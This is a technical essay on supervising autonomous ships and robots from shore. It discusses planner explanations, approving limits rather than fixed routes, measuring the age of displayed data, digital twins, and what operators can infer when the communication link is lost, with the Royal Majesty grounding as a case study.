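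On scales from 0 to 10, the officers generally rated the explanations as useful for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning, and they liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that the explanations gave them enough information to accept or decline a manoeuvre. Their answers suggested that the explanations added to their workload. One officer paid little attention to the explanation in the first encounter because the route on the map was clear enough. Another thought explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved.

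Jose and colleagues conclude that it may be best to provide explanations on request. In their review, Zhang and colleagues go further, proposing a system that estimates the operator's mental state and adjusts how much it explains. A button for requesting explanations seems a safer starting point, since it doesn't depend on a computer correctly judging how busy someone is. The planned route should still be visible without a click, as should the warning that a vessel's position is old.

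The study is a first look at how officers react to such a display. Every officer saw explanations in every encounter, so we can't tell whether the explanations changed any decisions. Jose and colleagues say that more work is needed to find out whether decisions improve, and that the display's novelty may have raised the ratings. The officers could also pause the encounters, which an operator on shore can't do.

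*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026), a larger survey, gives some reason for caution. The respondents, 66 maritime professionals and students, saw pictures of two encounters, first without and then with an assistant's recommendation. The explanation scored how important speed and rudder were to the recommendation. Respondents found the output easy to understand, but most disagreed that they had changed their intended action after seeing it.

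The explanations may still be useful. The assistant's advice was always correct, and the respondents' assessments largely matched the expected ones, so they had little reason to change their minds. A harder test would include encounters in which the officer or the assistant is wrong. The respondents' worries about faulty sensors, false satellite positions, and junior officers who stop judging traffic for themselves are further reasons to test such cases.

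Jose and colleagues did not test faulty input either, because their simulation gave the planner the exact positions of the other vessels. On a real ship, an error in a vessel's position would produce wrong costs, and the software would turn these into an explanation that reads as clearly as a correct one. A vessel that the ship has not detected adds nothing to the calculated collision risk of any route. If it is the only vessel nearby, the planner keeps the original route, and the operator gets no explanation because the software produces one only when the planner proposes a manoeuvre.

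### How long an approved plan lasts

When an operator accepts a manoeuvre in this system, the ship follows the chosen route for only five seconds before the planner runs again with newer data. If the operator approves a turn fifteen minutes before the vessels are due to pass, the planner will run another 180 times in the meantime, and any of those runs can replace the approved route.

The officers in the study were approving only a forecast of what the planner would choose. To give them time to think, the software simulated the traffic forward in five-second steps and ran the planner at each step until its plan first left the original route. The display then explained this future decision. The forecast was unlikely to be wrong, because the researchers had programmed all the other vessels to sail in straight lines.

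The ship often should change its plan. If the crossing vessel turns unexpectedly, the ship needs a new route even if the operator approved the old one. But small errors in the data can also change the plan. In the basic version of the planner, once a vessel is predicted to pass within a set safety distance, the risk factor typically varies inversely with the fourth power of the predicted distance. If a new radar measurement increases that distance by 19 per cent, the risk factor halves.

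In the invented example, halving the collision risk on both turns lowers the chosen route's total from 5 to 4 and the smaller turn's from 5.5 to 3.5, so the planner switches to the smaller turn. If the next measurement puts the vessel back where it was, the planner switches back. The operator sees the planned route jump back and forth although neither ship has done anything new.

Designers can make the planner switch plans less readily. *The Branching-Course MPC Algorithm for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2019) describes a planner that works with noisy radar data and changes its plan only if the new one scores better by at least a set amount. If the planner in the example required an improvement of at least 1, it would keep the larger turn, because the smaller one is better by only 0.5.

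*A COLREGs-Compliant Motion Planner for Autonomous Maneuvering of Marine Vessels* (2020) applies a similar idea to the rules, with one threshold for entering a rule situation and another for leaving it. For example, the ship might start treating a vessel as a collision risk when the predicted passing distance falls below 500 metres, and stop only when it rises above 700. A prediction that wavers between 550 and 650 metres has no effect. Both methods make the displayed plan steadier, but thresholds set too far apart also make the ship slow to respond to a real change.

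*Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant With COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17* describes a ship control system that runs three planners at once. One finds an energy-saving route for the voyage, the second adjusts it for traffic and the collision regulations, and the third handles emergencies at short range. If the operator's chart shows only the second planner's route, the ship may follow a different one in an emergency, when the operator is watching most closely. The display should show which planner the ship is following and update as soon as that changes.

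### Sending the plan or recomputing it ashore

Sending the ship's plan ashore takes much less bandwidth than sending all the data a copy of the planner there would need to recompute it. A route of 20 points at 16 bytes each takes 320 bytes, so sending it every five seconds uses about half a kilobit a second. The copy would need data on fifty surrounding vessels, which takes around 16 kilobits a second at the rates assumed earlier.

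A plan sent by the ship also records the route the ship chose, whereas a plan recomputed ashore only predicts it. The planner that Johansen and colleagues describe involves no randomness, so two copies will choose the same route if their inputs are identical. If the ship leaves a doubtful radar echo out of its telemetry, the copy ashore plans without it. A planner designed to avoid switching routes also needs its previous plan as an input, so a copy that has missed an update may keep to a route the ship has already abandoned.

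When two routes have nearly equal costs, a tiny difference in the inputs can produce a visibly different plan. The candidate routes are 15 degrees apart. At 12 knots, a ship that turns 45 degrees instead of 30 will be about 150 metres farther to the side after two minutes, ignoring the time it takes to turn. The operator could see a route that passes well clear of a fishing boat while the ship heads much closer to it.

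Besides its possible use when the link fails, the copy can show things that a transmitted line can't, such as what the ship would do if the other vessel turned. The operator can also use it to compare further alternatives without using the link. For ordinary supervision, though, the ship should send its own plan, and the display should draw anything recomputed ashore in a different style. The explanation should come from the same run of the ship's planner as the route, because an explanation from another run might accurately describe a decision the ship never made.

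Each plan also needs a number and the time the ship calculated it, so that when the operator clicks "approve", the message identifies the approved plan. If the ship has since replaced that plan, its software can check whether the new one differs in any way that matters, instead of automatically applying the approval to it.

### Approving limits instead of a route

Deciding which differences matter is the harder problem. If the ship has to keep exactly to the approved route, it can't respond when the other vessel turns. If it has to ask for approval again after every change, the operator could face a new request every five seconds. If it changes the route without asking, it may never follow the one the operator approved.

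The operator would do better to approve limits within which the ship may replan. In the crossing encounter, the limits might require the ship to pass behind the other vessel, stay at least 500 metres from all traffic, remain within half a nautical mile of the original track and begin the turn within four minutes. The ship could then change from a 30-degree turn to a 45-degree one without further approval. Passing in front of the other vessel would need a new decision from the operator.

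Existing planners could probably handle this without much redesign. Jose and colleagues' software already filters candidate routes to find, say, the best-scoring turn to port. A similar filter could remove every route that crosses an approved limit before the planner selects one. The chart would show the limits as a corridor around the planned route and a minimum passing distance around each vessel. The route could shift within the corridor without an alarm, but the system would alert the operator when the route neared the edge.

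Sometimes no route will satisfy all the limits. The ship should then report to the operator which limit it can't meet. Under Porathe's principle that the software must always have a plan, it also needs a plan for while it waits for an answer, such as slowing down, and the operator should know that plan in advance. An emergency manoeuvre must be able to override all the limits, so that the ship can leave its corridor to avoid hitting another vessel.

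Limits are harder to check before approval, however, because the operator must consider every route that might fit inside a corridor instead of one line on a chart. A busy operator may be tempted to approve a corridor so wide that it rules out almost nothing. Designers could reduce this problem by having the software display the worst case the limits allow, such as the closest pass.

Jose and colleagues' study doesn't show how well operators would set such limits, because the officers could only accept or decline. Limits alone would not have satisfied the three officers who declined the manoeuvre in the head-on encounter, because they wanted to speak to the other ships first and then agree on a manoeuvre that the rules don't normally allow. The operator would need a way to enter that agreement into the planner, so that it could stop counting the manoeuvre as a breach and predict the other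 ships' movements correctly.

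## Measuring how far the display lags behind the asset

The positions and plans on the operator's chart are always somewhat out of date. If a turn must begin within four minutes of the ship's request for approval, and the request is already one minute old, the operator has at most three minutes left. The operator needs to know how old the displayed information is before relying on it.

This is the age of information, which Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, write as a formula:

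Δ(t) = t − u(t)

Here t is the current time and u(t) is the time at which the source generated the newest update received. Between updates, the age grows by one second every second. When an update arrives, the age drops to the time that update spent in transit. A graph of the age over time therefore has a sawtooth shape.

### Generated or received

The time since the last message arrived is easier to measure than the age of the data, because it takes only one clock, but it leaves out the transmission delay. Suppose the coastal ship sends one update a second and each takes exactly 30 seconds to reach the shore. The time since the last message never exceeds 1 second, but the displayed position is between 30 and 31 seconds old. At 12 knots, the ship is at least 185 metres ahead of that position. A connection light that turns red after five seconds without a message would stay green.

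Pilots have had a similar problem with weather displays. In the United States, a provider combines images from many ground radars into one mosaic and sends it to aircraft. Garmin's *Weather Product Age* explains that the age on the cockpit screen is the time since the provider compiled the mosaic, not since the radars scanned the sky. The US accident investigator, the NTSB (2012), warned that in extreme cases the oldest data could be 15 to 20 minutes older than the screen indicates.

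The warning followed two fatal accidents. AOPA's *NTSB warns of in-cockpit weather delays* describes one in which a light aircraft broke up in a developing rain shower in Texas in 2011, killing all five people on board. The last three weather images the pilot received should have displayed an age of one minute, but they showed conditions six, seven and almost eight minutes old. The aircraft would have appeared clear of the rain on those images.

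Software on a ship can merge radar echoes and AIS broadcasts into one traffic picture. If it stamps the picture with the time of merging, a vessel that the radar last detected forty seconds ago gets a fresh timestamp. Each measurement should instead keep the time at which the sensor took it.

OPC UA, a standard for exchanging data between industrial machines, defines two timestamps for a value. Under the OPC Foundation's *7.11.3 SourceTimestamp*, the source stamps the value as close to the measurement as possible, and every server that later handles the value must pass that time on unchanged. Each server also adds its own timestamp, which the OPC Foundation's *7.11.4 ServerTimestamp* defines as the time the server received the value or the value was known to be accurate.

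The server's timestamp is useful for devices that report only changes. In the OPC Foundation's example, a device checks a reading every half second and last sent a value three minutes ago. As long as the connection is good, the lack of a new value means the reading hasn't changed, so the server renews its own timestamp every half second. The source timestamp is three minutes old, but the value is still correct.

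Many facts about a ship, such as whether its engine is running, are reported only when they change. An operator can take silence to mean that nothing has changed only if the link is working, and with a 30-second delay, silence shows only that nothing had changed 30 seconds ago. The ship can remove the doubt by regularly sending a timestamped confirmation that the engine is still running.

For such facts, *Information Latency* (2026) points to a related measure, the age of incorrect information, which is how long the receiver's picture has been wrong. An operator can't read it live, because that would require knowing the true state, but engineers can calculate it after a trial by comparing the ship's log with a recording of the display.

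### Two clocks that disagree

Calculating the true age of the displayed data requires a timestamp from the ship's clock and the current time from a clock ashore. If the ship's clock is 20 seconds fast, a 30-second delay looks like 10 seconds. If it is 35 seconds fast, the calculated age is minus 5 seconds, which at least reveals the error.

Uysal, Kaya and colleagues (2021), in *Age of Information in Practice*, show that a constant difference between the clocks shifts the average age by exactly that difference. They compare ways of reducing the difference. Clocks set by GPS are accurate to tens of nanoseconds. The Network Time Protocol, which computers use to set their clocks over a network, is accurate to about 0.1 milliseconds on a fast local network and a few tens of milliseconds across continents. Either is accurate enough for a ship, which moves only 31 centimetres in 50 milliseconds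 at 12 knots. GPS is convenient because the ship usually carries a receiver already, but interference with the signal could then affect both the ship's position and its timestamps.

Without a shared clock, a shore station can estimate the one-way delay by sending a short message to the ship and halving the time until the reply arrives. This is wrong if one direction is slower. If the message takes 100 milliseconds to reach the ship and the reply takes 900, the estimate is 500 milliseconds each way, and clocks set from it end up 400 milliseconds apart.

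The round-trip time can serve as a cautious estimate of the one-way delay. The 563 milliseconds that the finishing robot took to confirm a command includes the time the command took to reach the robot and leaves out the time before the next update, so it does not measure the age of the robot's displayed position.

### Why averages mislead

With a constant delay and regular updates, the average age is the delay plus half the interval between updates. In the example with the 30-second delay, the average is 30.5 seconds, and the age always stays within half a second of it. Real links are less regular, so the average is a much less reliable guide to what the operator will see.

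Irregular updates raise the average age of the displayed data even if the number of updates stays the same. If updates arrive every ten seconds without delay, the data are five seconds old on average. If the gaps alternate between 1 and 19 seconds, the average gap is still ten seconds, but the average age is about nine, because an operator who glances at the screen at a random moment has a 95 per cent chance of looking during a long gap. *Information Latency*, which studies the economic cost of old information, also concludes that neither average delay nor average update frequency fully describes an information system.

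Two links can also deliver data of the same average age but differ greatly in safety. Suppose one ship's data are always about 2 seconds old, while another's are 1 second old 98 per cent of the time and 51 seconds old the other 2 per cent. Both average 2 seconds, but the second ship's operator sometimes sees a picture almost a minute old.

Two measures reveal the difference. Both require a limit, τ, above which the data are too old for their purpose:

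- the share of time above the limit, P = the fraction of time for which Δ > τ
- the mean excess, E = the average of Δ − τ during that time

With a limit of 5 seconds, the steady link's lag never exceeds the limit, while the other link's lag exceeds it 2 per cent of the time, by a mean of 46 seconds. Two per cent of a day is 29 minutes, which could be hundreds of brief delays or one long one, so a report on a link should also give the longest continuous period above the limit.

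The obvious way to reduce the age is to send updates more often, but this can make it worse. If updates enter a link faster than it can deliver them, they queue, and the newest waits behind older ones. Yates and colleagues give the average age for a simple queue in which updates appear at random moments and take varying times to deliver:

average age = S × (1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1 − ρ))

S is the average time to deliver one update once its turn comes, and ρ is the fraction of time the link is busy. If S is one second and the link is busy 10 per cent of the time, the average age is 11 seconds because updates are rare. The average age is lowest, at 3.5 seconds, when the link is busy 53 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent, it rises above 10 seconds again because updates wait in a queue.

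Replacing the waiting update whenever a new one arrives solves most of this. Under the same formula's assumptions, the average age at 90 per cent falls from 10.2 seconds to 2.5. This works for positions, since nobody needs an old position once there is a newer one, but not for alarms, because a fire alarm still matters after a later message arrives.

Uysal and colleagues found the same pattern on real networks. With TCP, the internet protocol that resends lost data, the age of the data rose sharply once the sending rate passed a certain point, while with UDP, which doesn't resend, it levelled off. They recommend using UDP with software that sends the newest update first.

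### From seconds to metres

Operators judge a crossing by distance, so the age of the displayed data is easier to use in metres than in seconds. The simplest conversion is to multiply age by speed. At 12 knots, an age of 5 seconds corresponds to 31 metres and 60 seconds to 370 metres.

If the symbol stays at the last reported position, the product is the farthest the ship can be from it, provided the ship hasn't sped up. A ship that turns ends up closer to that position than one that goes straight. But if the twin extrapolates, the symbol moves too, and a turn can make the error larger than the product. If a ship turned 90 degrees immediately after its last update while its symbol kept going straight, the two would be about 520 metres apart after 60 seconds, ignoring the time the turn takes.

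The conversion also gives an age of zero metres for any ship that was stationary at the last update, however old that update is. This can be falsely reassuring, because the ship may have started moving since. Using the highest speed the ship could have reached by now avoids this mistake.

The error caused by a delay in showing a change of mode cannot be measured as a distance. If the ship has switched from its ordinary planner to its emergency planner and the display does not yet show it, the operator's picture of what the ship will do next is immediately wrong, even if the displayed position is accurate to the metre.

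Other vessels also move during the delay. Two ships approaching head-on at 12 knots each get 740 metres closer in 60 seconds. Data on the other vessel are also usually older than data on the ship itself. If the radar detected the other vessel 10 seconds before the ship sent its update, and the link took another 5 seconds, the vessel's displayed position is 15 seconds old, while the ship's own may be only 5 seconds old.

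Speed times age is a poor guide for readings such as temperatures. Yates and colleagues note that the error from old data levels off in a stable system but grows exponentially in an unstable one. A cooling system with a working thermostat keeps the temperature near its target, so even an old reading stays roughly right. If the thermostat fails, the old reading may soon be useless.

### A robot arm on seven networks

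Tian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *K-AoI*, tested the conversion with a six-joint robot arm at the University of Warwick. They call the product of age and speed the kinematic age of information. The arm's twin ran in Unity, a program for building 3D scenes. An operator moved the twin's joints with sliders, and software sent the new joint positions to the physical arm five times a second.

The team used a program to imitate poor networks between the computer and the arm. The seven conditions ranged from an ideal connection to a satellite link with a 500-millisecond delay, 50 milliseconds of variation in that delay, 1 per cent of messages lost and a capacity of 5 megabits a second. In each of 11 trials, the operator worked through all seven for 30 seconds each, starting with the ideal condition and repeating it at the end. To keep the movement comparable, the operator swung one joint through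 60 degrees every four seconds and another through 40 degrees every six. The team discarded the first two seconds of data after each change of network, leaving about five minutes for each of the poorer conditions.

Tian and colleagues set the age limit at 200 milliseconds, a delay at which earlier studies had found that operators perform worse. The distance in the last column is the 95th percentile, so 95 per cent of the calculated distances were smaller.

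| Network | Added delay | Time above 200 ms | Mean excess | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0 ms | 0.7% | 1 ms | 31 mm |
| Local network | 1 ms | 1.3% | 1 ms | 50 mm |
| Good Wi-Fi | 10 ms | 5.5% | 6 ms | 51 mm |
| Congested Wi-Fi | 40 ms | 22.3% | 36 ms | 71 mm |
| 4G | 60 ms | 24.8% | 36 ms | 64 mm |
| Poor 4G | 150 ms | 53.2% | 129 ms | 129 mm |
| Satellite | 500 ms | 80.6% | 454 ms | 393 mm |

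The rise from 31 to 393 millimetres is large enough to matter for almost any task with a robot arm. But factors other than the network also affect the distances. Between the ideal connection and the local network, the 99th percentile of age rose only from 199 to 200 milliseconds, while the distance rose by more than half. Perhaps the arm moved faster, or paused less, on the local network.

The age limit also equals the interval at which the software forwarded positions, 200 milliseconds. Even on a perfect network, the data could be almost that old just before the next update, so a few milliseconds of extra delay could push it over the limit. On good Wi-Fi, the age was above the limit 5.5 per cent of the time, but by only 6 milliseconds on average. A slightly higher limit would probably have made that network look almost perfect.

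A more serious problem is that the team's formula counts age from the time the source generated an update, but their logging software recorded the time since the last message arrived. A constant delay doesn't change the time since the last arrival, as the example of the 30-second delay shows, so the satellite link's delay must have made messages arrive less often. Tian and colleagues don't explain why this happened, but perhaps some program waited for a reply before sending the next message. The true ages would be higher than the logged ones by the time the newest message spent in transit.

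The team also calculated the distances by multiplication and didn't compare them with the measured distance between the twin and the arm. Such a comparison would have shown how well the conversion works when a joint swings back and forth.

Tian and colleagues argue that the distance adds information that age alone lacks. They ranked the moments in each condition by age and again by distance. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.22 to 0.66, where 1 would mean they were identical. Correlations below 1 make sense for an arm that keeps stopping and starting. For a ship at a steady 12 knots, the correlation would be 1, because the distance in metres is the age in seconds multiplied by 6.2. Converting age to metres still makes the figure easier to read, but it adds information only when the speed varies.

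They also tried to fit a standard statistical curve for extreme values to the rare long delays, but it failed to fit in six of the seven conditions. One reason they give is that their imitation networks produced only limited variation in delay, while real mobile and long-distance networks occasionally have much longer delays. The mean excess on a real satellite link could therefore be larger than in the table.

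For remote oversight, the direction of data flow matters most. In this experiment the operator moved the twin and the robot followed, so the calculated gap is how far the arm lagged behind the operator's commands. When a supervisor monitors an asset, the asset moves first and the display follows. Tian and colleagues also did not measure how well the operator performed, so the results don't show how out of date or how far from the asset's true position a display can be before people begin to make mistakes.

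### A twin that moves before the robot

When the operator drives the twin, designers can make the delay almost imperceptible. Yelchuri, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *RoboTwin*, did this for remote surgery with two twins, one beside the operator and one beside the robot.

The operator moves a stylus, and the local twin follows with almost no delay. When the simulated tool touches a surface, the stylus pushes back. The local twin sends the gripper's position, and whether it is open or closed, to the remote twin, which works out how each joint has to move and passes the commands to the robot. The remote twin can also block or change an unsafe command.

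In the other direction, the remote twin compares a depth camera's view of the real workspace with the view from a simulated camera in the same place. It sends back only the differences, such as a new tool on the table. Yelchuri and colleagues found that this took 25 times less bandwidth than sending everything the camera captured.

In one study, 17 people were asked to trace a printed spiral with a pen held by a robot arm, using either video or a local digital twin, with a round-trip delay of 1 or 100 milliseconds. They rated the work as less demanding with the twin on all six scales of a standard workload questionnaire. In the sample drawings, the line made with video and a 100-millisecond delay often left the path, while the line made with the twin was steadier. The researchers did not report measured drawing errors or a statistical test of the ratings.

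The local twin helps because people steer better when they see the effect of a movement at once. But it shows the effect the movement should have. The remote twin sends commands without receiving the robot's position in return, a method Yelchuri and colleagues call "fire and forget". The force on the stylus also comes from the simulation. If the robot jammed, the local twin would keep moving. The camera comparison might show the stationary arm as an unexpected object, but the team didn't test this.

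A supervisor who relied on such a display could miss the failures they are there to catch. Suppose the coastal ship's operator orders a turn to starboard and the twin starts turning immediately. The screen would look the same whether the ship was turning, had rejected the order or had never received it. Like the finishing robot's display, a ship's display can distinguish request from result, by showing the ordered course as an outline and the last reported position as a solid symbol.

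Extrapolation can hide delay just as well. If a twin calculates the ship's present position from 30-second-old data, the ship's symbol moves smoothly across the chart even when updates slow down. The better the motion model, the less the operator will notice the delay. Showing the age of the data is therefore more important for an extrapolated symbol than for a frozen one.

### Setting an age limit for each item

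A single age limit for the whole screen would be too strict for some items and too lax for others. A reasonable starting point for each item's limit is the largest error that would not change the operator's decision, divided by the fastest rate at which the item is likely to change. The figures below illustrate this for the coastal ship and are not recommended values.

| Item | Acceptable error | Fastest likely change | Age limit |
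|---|---|---|---|
| Own position | 100 m | 6.2 m/s | 16 s |
| Distance to an oncoming vessel | 100 m | 12.3 m/s | 8 s |
| Heading | 10° | 1° per second | 10 s |
| Cooling-water temperature | 5 °C | 0.1 °C per second | 50 s |

The method doesn't work for the ship's mode, which can change completely in an instant. The ship should report a change of mode immediately and confirm the current mode every few seconds, so that the operator soon notices if the confirmations stop.

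The operator also needs time to act on what the display shows. Suppose the crossing vessel turns unexpectedly and the ship has two minutes to begin a different manoeuvre. If the operator needs 60 seconds to understand the change and decide, and the order takes 5 seconds to reach the ship, the display must show the turn within 55 seconds of it happening. When this limit is shorter than the one from the table, the designer should use it instead.

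The limit on the data's age must be longer than the age the data normally reach just before an update. If the oncoming vessel's position comes only from a broadcast every ten seconds, a limit of eight seconds will raise a warning in every cycle, and the operator will learn to ignore it. Raising the limit stops the warnings but leaves the operator with a larger error than the decision allows. The designer would do better to find a faster source, such as radar, or to have the ship keep a greater distance from other traffic.

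Once an item passes its age limit, the display has to make that obvious. Garmin's *GPSMAP 695/696 Owner's Manual* describes a cockpit weather display that sets an expiry time for each type of weather data and removes anything older. That may be reasonable for a rain shower, but if a chart removes a vessel because its data is old, the area looks like open water. The chart should keep the vessel and change its outline. It can also draw a circle around the last measured position to show how far the vessel could have travelled since.

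The display should give each value's age in seconds, because a clock time forces the operator to subtract. A system ashore has to count the age, since a ship can't send a warning that its messages have stopped arriving. If a value has no timestamp, the display should mark its age as unknown instead of treating it as new.

Software also needs to know when data have expired, so that it doesn't use them to calculate a passing distance. The OPC Foundation's *7.11 DataValue* labels each value as good, uncertain or bad, and requires programs to check the label before using the value. A designer could make the label change to uncertain when an item passes its age limit. But under the same standard, servers that can't assess quality must label everything good, so a "good" label may only mean that the value's quality was never assessed.

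With fifty vessels on the chart, a slow link could push every item past its limit within seconds. A single message that the link to this ship is slow, with the age of the newest data, would then help the operator more than fifty separate warnings.

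## Keeping the operator informed when the link is lost

An age limit warns the operator that a position has become too old to rely on. If the link fails completely, every item on the display passes its limit within a minute or so, and the warnings no longer help. Suppose this happens to the coastal ship shortly before its planned turn to starboard. The operator can't stop or redirect the ship, but can still call the crossing vessel by radio, ask the coastguard to warn other traffic or send a tug. To choose, they need to know where the ship probably is, what it is probably doing, and how far wrong each estimate could be.

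### Four ways to show a silent ship

In the outage Porathe describes, the camera and radar images go blank, the ship's symbol disappears from the electronic chart, and the operator has to work out the ship's movement in their head. A blank screen is hard to overlook and doesn't mislead the operator about the ship's position. But it also removes the ship's last known position, its planned turn and the nearby vessels, which are still useful. An operator with five other ships to watch may not remember them.

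Freezing the display keeps this information, but the chart then shows only a past moment. At 12 knots, the ship moves another 370 metres from its symbol every minute. A frozen camera image is riskier than a frozen chart, because open water looks much the same live or frozen. Turning the image grey and printing its age across it would make it obvious that the image is frozen.

When the link is lost, the display can keep the ship's symbol moving by extrapolating its position. The simplest method continues the last course and speed, so the coastal ship's symbol continues straight where the ship turns. A better method moves the symbol along the last plan the ship sent. In van de Merwe's display the planned track covers 18 minutes, so the shore would already have the plan and could replay it without new software. Both methods show only one of the positions the ship could be in, and both look like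 normal operation unless the symbol's appearance changes.

A growing region shows the other positions where the ship could be. The most cautious choice is a circle around the last measured position, with a radius equal to the ship's top speed multiplied by the time since that measurement. For a top speed of 12 knots, the radius is 370 metres after one minute and two nautical miles after ten. The circle includes almost every position the ship could have reached, but it soon covers too much water to be useful.

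The region shrinks if the software assumes that the ship has kept to the limits the operator approved. If the ship must stay within half a nautical mile of its track and keep moving forward, after ten minutes it is somewhere in a strip one mile wide and two miles long, about a sixth of the circle's area. The ship may be outside the strip if it has broken those limits, for example because of a jammed rudder or an emergency manoeuvre.

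A display can combine these by drawing the replayed plan as a dashed line inside the strip, with the circle faintly behind it. The line helps the operator decide where to send a tug, and the strip shows which fishing boats to warn. Designers would need to test whether operators understand the combined display, since people may mistake the middle of a region for the ship's actual position.

Near the coast, the operator may not need to estimate the ship's position, because shore radar and AIS receivers can still provide its position, course and speed during the outage. The display should switch to this data and label its source. The data can also help explain why the link was lost. A ship that still broadcasts on AIS probably has a communication fault, while a radar echo with no broadcast could mean that the ship has lost power. Neither source shows what the ship has detected or what it plans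 to do.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground on a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island. The ship was about 17 miles from where the officers on watch thought it was, according to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

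These officers were on the ship's own bridge, and the link that failed was the cable between the GPS receiver and its antenna. In a letter about the accident, NTSB (1997) explained that about 52 minutes after departure, the connection had separated enough for the receiver to switch to dead reckoning, which extrapolates a position from the last known one using the ship's heading and speed.

The receiver kept supplying positions, and the autopilot kept steering by them. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's programmers had not made it check for this mark or for the change of mode. From then on, the autopilot no longer corrected for wind, current and waves, which pushed the ship west-southwest of its track. Even a drift of half a knot adds up to 17 nautical miles in 34 hours.

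The autopilot had a safeguard against bad positions, which NTSB (1995) described in an earlier letter. It calculated its own position by dead reckoning and compared this with the receiver's. If the two were within 200 metres of each other, it accepted the receiver's data. Otherwise, it sounded a loud alarm and displayed a warning. This test is sensible while the receiver is using satellites. But once the receiver was also dead reckoning, the test compared two positions calculated without allowing for the wind, and these could agree to within 200 metres however far the wind had carried the ship.

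The crew had better evidence available on the bridge. *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal*, in *Professional Mariner*, reports that a lookout called out "blue and white water dead ahead" and that the second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing. After the grounding, a plot using Loran-C, a radio navigation system independent of GPS, showed the ship on the shoal. The coast of Nantucket appeared on the radar once someone increased its range.

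The contributing factors listed in NTSB (1997) include inadequate international standards for training officers to use such electronic systems and for designing, installing and testing them. The accident is one more reason for a display ashore to draw extrapolated positions differently from measured ones. It also suggests that software should check an extrapolated position against a new measurement, such as a shore radar echo, because a second extrapolation from the same data cannot check the first.

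### Why a missed decision matters more than drift

Wind and current cause little error over a short outage. If a display has the ship's speed wrong by half a knot (0.26 metres a second), after a minute it shows the ship about 15 metres from its true position.

Now suppose the display has the speed right but misses a turn. The symbol goes straight on while the ship turns through an angle θ, and both travel at speed v for a time t. If the ship turns instantly, the distance between them is

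gap = 2 × v × t × sin(θ/2)

At 12 knots, a ship covers 370 metres in a minute, so for a 30-degree turn the gap is 2 × 370 × sin 15°, or about 190 metres. That is roughly twelve times the error from the half-knot mistake. Real ships take time to turn, but if this one turns by one degree a second, the gap after a minute is still about 145 metres, more than nine times the half-knot error.

| Time since last update | Speed wrong by half a knot | Missed 30° turn | Radius of the cautious circle |
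|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 15 m | 190 m | 370 m |
| 3 minutes | 46 m | 580 m | 1.1 km |
| 10 minutes | 150 m | 1.9 km | 3.7 km |

The ratio stays at about twelve while the ship holds its new course, because both errors grow steadily with time. Missing the turn produces as much position error as getting the speed wrong by 6.2 knots. But ships that turn to avoid a collision usually turn back. If this one returns to its original heading after six minutes, the error from the missed turn stops growing at about 1,150 metres. The error from drift keeps growing and reaches the same size after an hour and a quarter.

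When a ship in traffic loses its link for a few minutes, designers gain most by predicting the ship's decisions. A more detailed model of currents or the hull would remove only a few metres of error, leaving the hundreds of metres that come from not predicting those decisions. When a ship is out of contact for a day in mid-ocean, drift matters far more, as it did for the *Royal Majesty*.

### Running the ship's decision software ashore

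Porathe proposes predicting the ship's decisions by running an exact copy of its decision software in the remote operation centre. While the link works, both copies receive the same ship sensor readings, AIS broadcasts, and messages from traffic centres and the operator. When the link fails, the copy ashore keeps running, and the operator watches a simulated ship do what the real one is probably doing.

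In the crossing encounter, the symbol on the chart would begin its turn at about the same time as the ship. Replaying the last transmitted plan would also achieve this. The copy is more useful than a replay when the ship has to make a decision that wasn't in the plan, such as how to respond to a third vessel that was already on the radar but still far away when the link failed.

The copy's predictions are only as good as its match with the original, and four things have to match.

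- **Version.** Both copies need the same program and the same settings. If a technician raises the minimum passing distance from 400 to 500 metres on the ship and forgets the copy ashore, the two may choose different turns in a close encounter.
- **Inputs.** The copy needs everything the ship's software uses, not just the normal telemetry.
- **Internal state.** Besides the previous plan, the copy needs the ship's record of how it has tracked each vessel so far. A copy that someone restarted ten minutes ago lacks this history unless the ship sends it.
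- **Timing.** A planner that runs every five seconds uses the data available at that instant. The copy has to process each message in the ship's order and by the ship's clock, instead of whenever it happens to arrive.

The copy must also account for the outage itself. A ship may behave differently once it loses contact, so a copy that still plans as if an operator were available will predict the wrong behaviour. A link can also fail in one direction only. If the ship-to-shore channel fails, the ship still receives messages and may sail on as normal, while the copy simulates the ship's emergency procedure. Each side should therefore regularly confirm the other's messages, so that the ship can start its procedure too if the confirmations stop.

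A mismatch can make the copy less accurate than a straight-line estimate of the ship's position. If the copy turns 30 degrees to port and the ship turns 30 degrees to starboard, they are 370 metres apart after a minute, about twice the error of a straight-line estimate.

Even a perfect match between the copy and the ship doesn't last. Porathe concedes that the simulation "will soon become obsolete" and recommends it only for short interruptions. The ship keeps sensing its surroundings after the link fails, but the copy no longer receives that data. Suppose the crossing vessel stops ninety seconds into the outage. The ship's radar detects this and its planner cancels the turn. The copy still shows the vessel holding its course and the ship turning to pass behind it. Better software wouldn't correct this, because the copy has no measurement showing that the vessel stopped.

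Shore radar could supply some of the missing measurements, and Porathe suggests that the copy might also receive AIS broadcasts through other vessels and coastal radio. These data improve the copy's picture of the traffic, but they can make it worse at predicting what the ship will do. If shore radar detects a kayak that the ship has missed, the copy will predict an evasive turn that the ship won't make. The display should show the kayak, but the copy should use only what the ship is likely to have detected.

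Porathe doesn't estimate how many minutes the copy would remain useful. That must depend on traffic. With no other vessel within 30 nautical miles, a ship approaching head-on at 12 knots would need 75 minutes to reach the coastal ship if both held their speed. With a crossing vessel four miles away, the copy could be wrong within a minute. No fixed time limit would therefore suit both cases. The display could instead drop the copy's forecast and show only the growing region once any known vessel is close enough for its next move to change the ship's plan.

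### What the ship does on its own

Most of what the operator can infer during an outage depends on what the ship does when it loses contact. The MUNIN project chose to have the ship stop. Porathe, who took part in that project, now thinks stopping is not always best and prefers a minimum risk condition, the safest state the ship can reach by itself in the circumstances.

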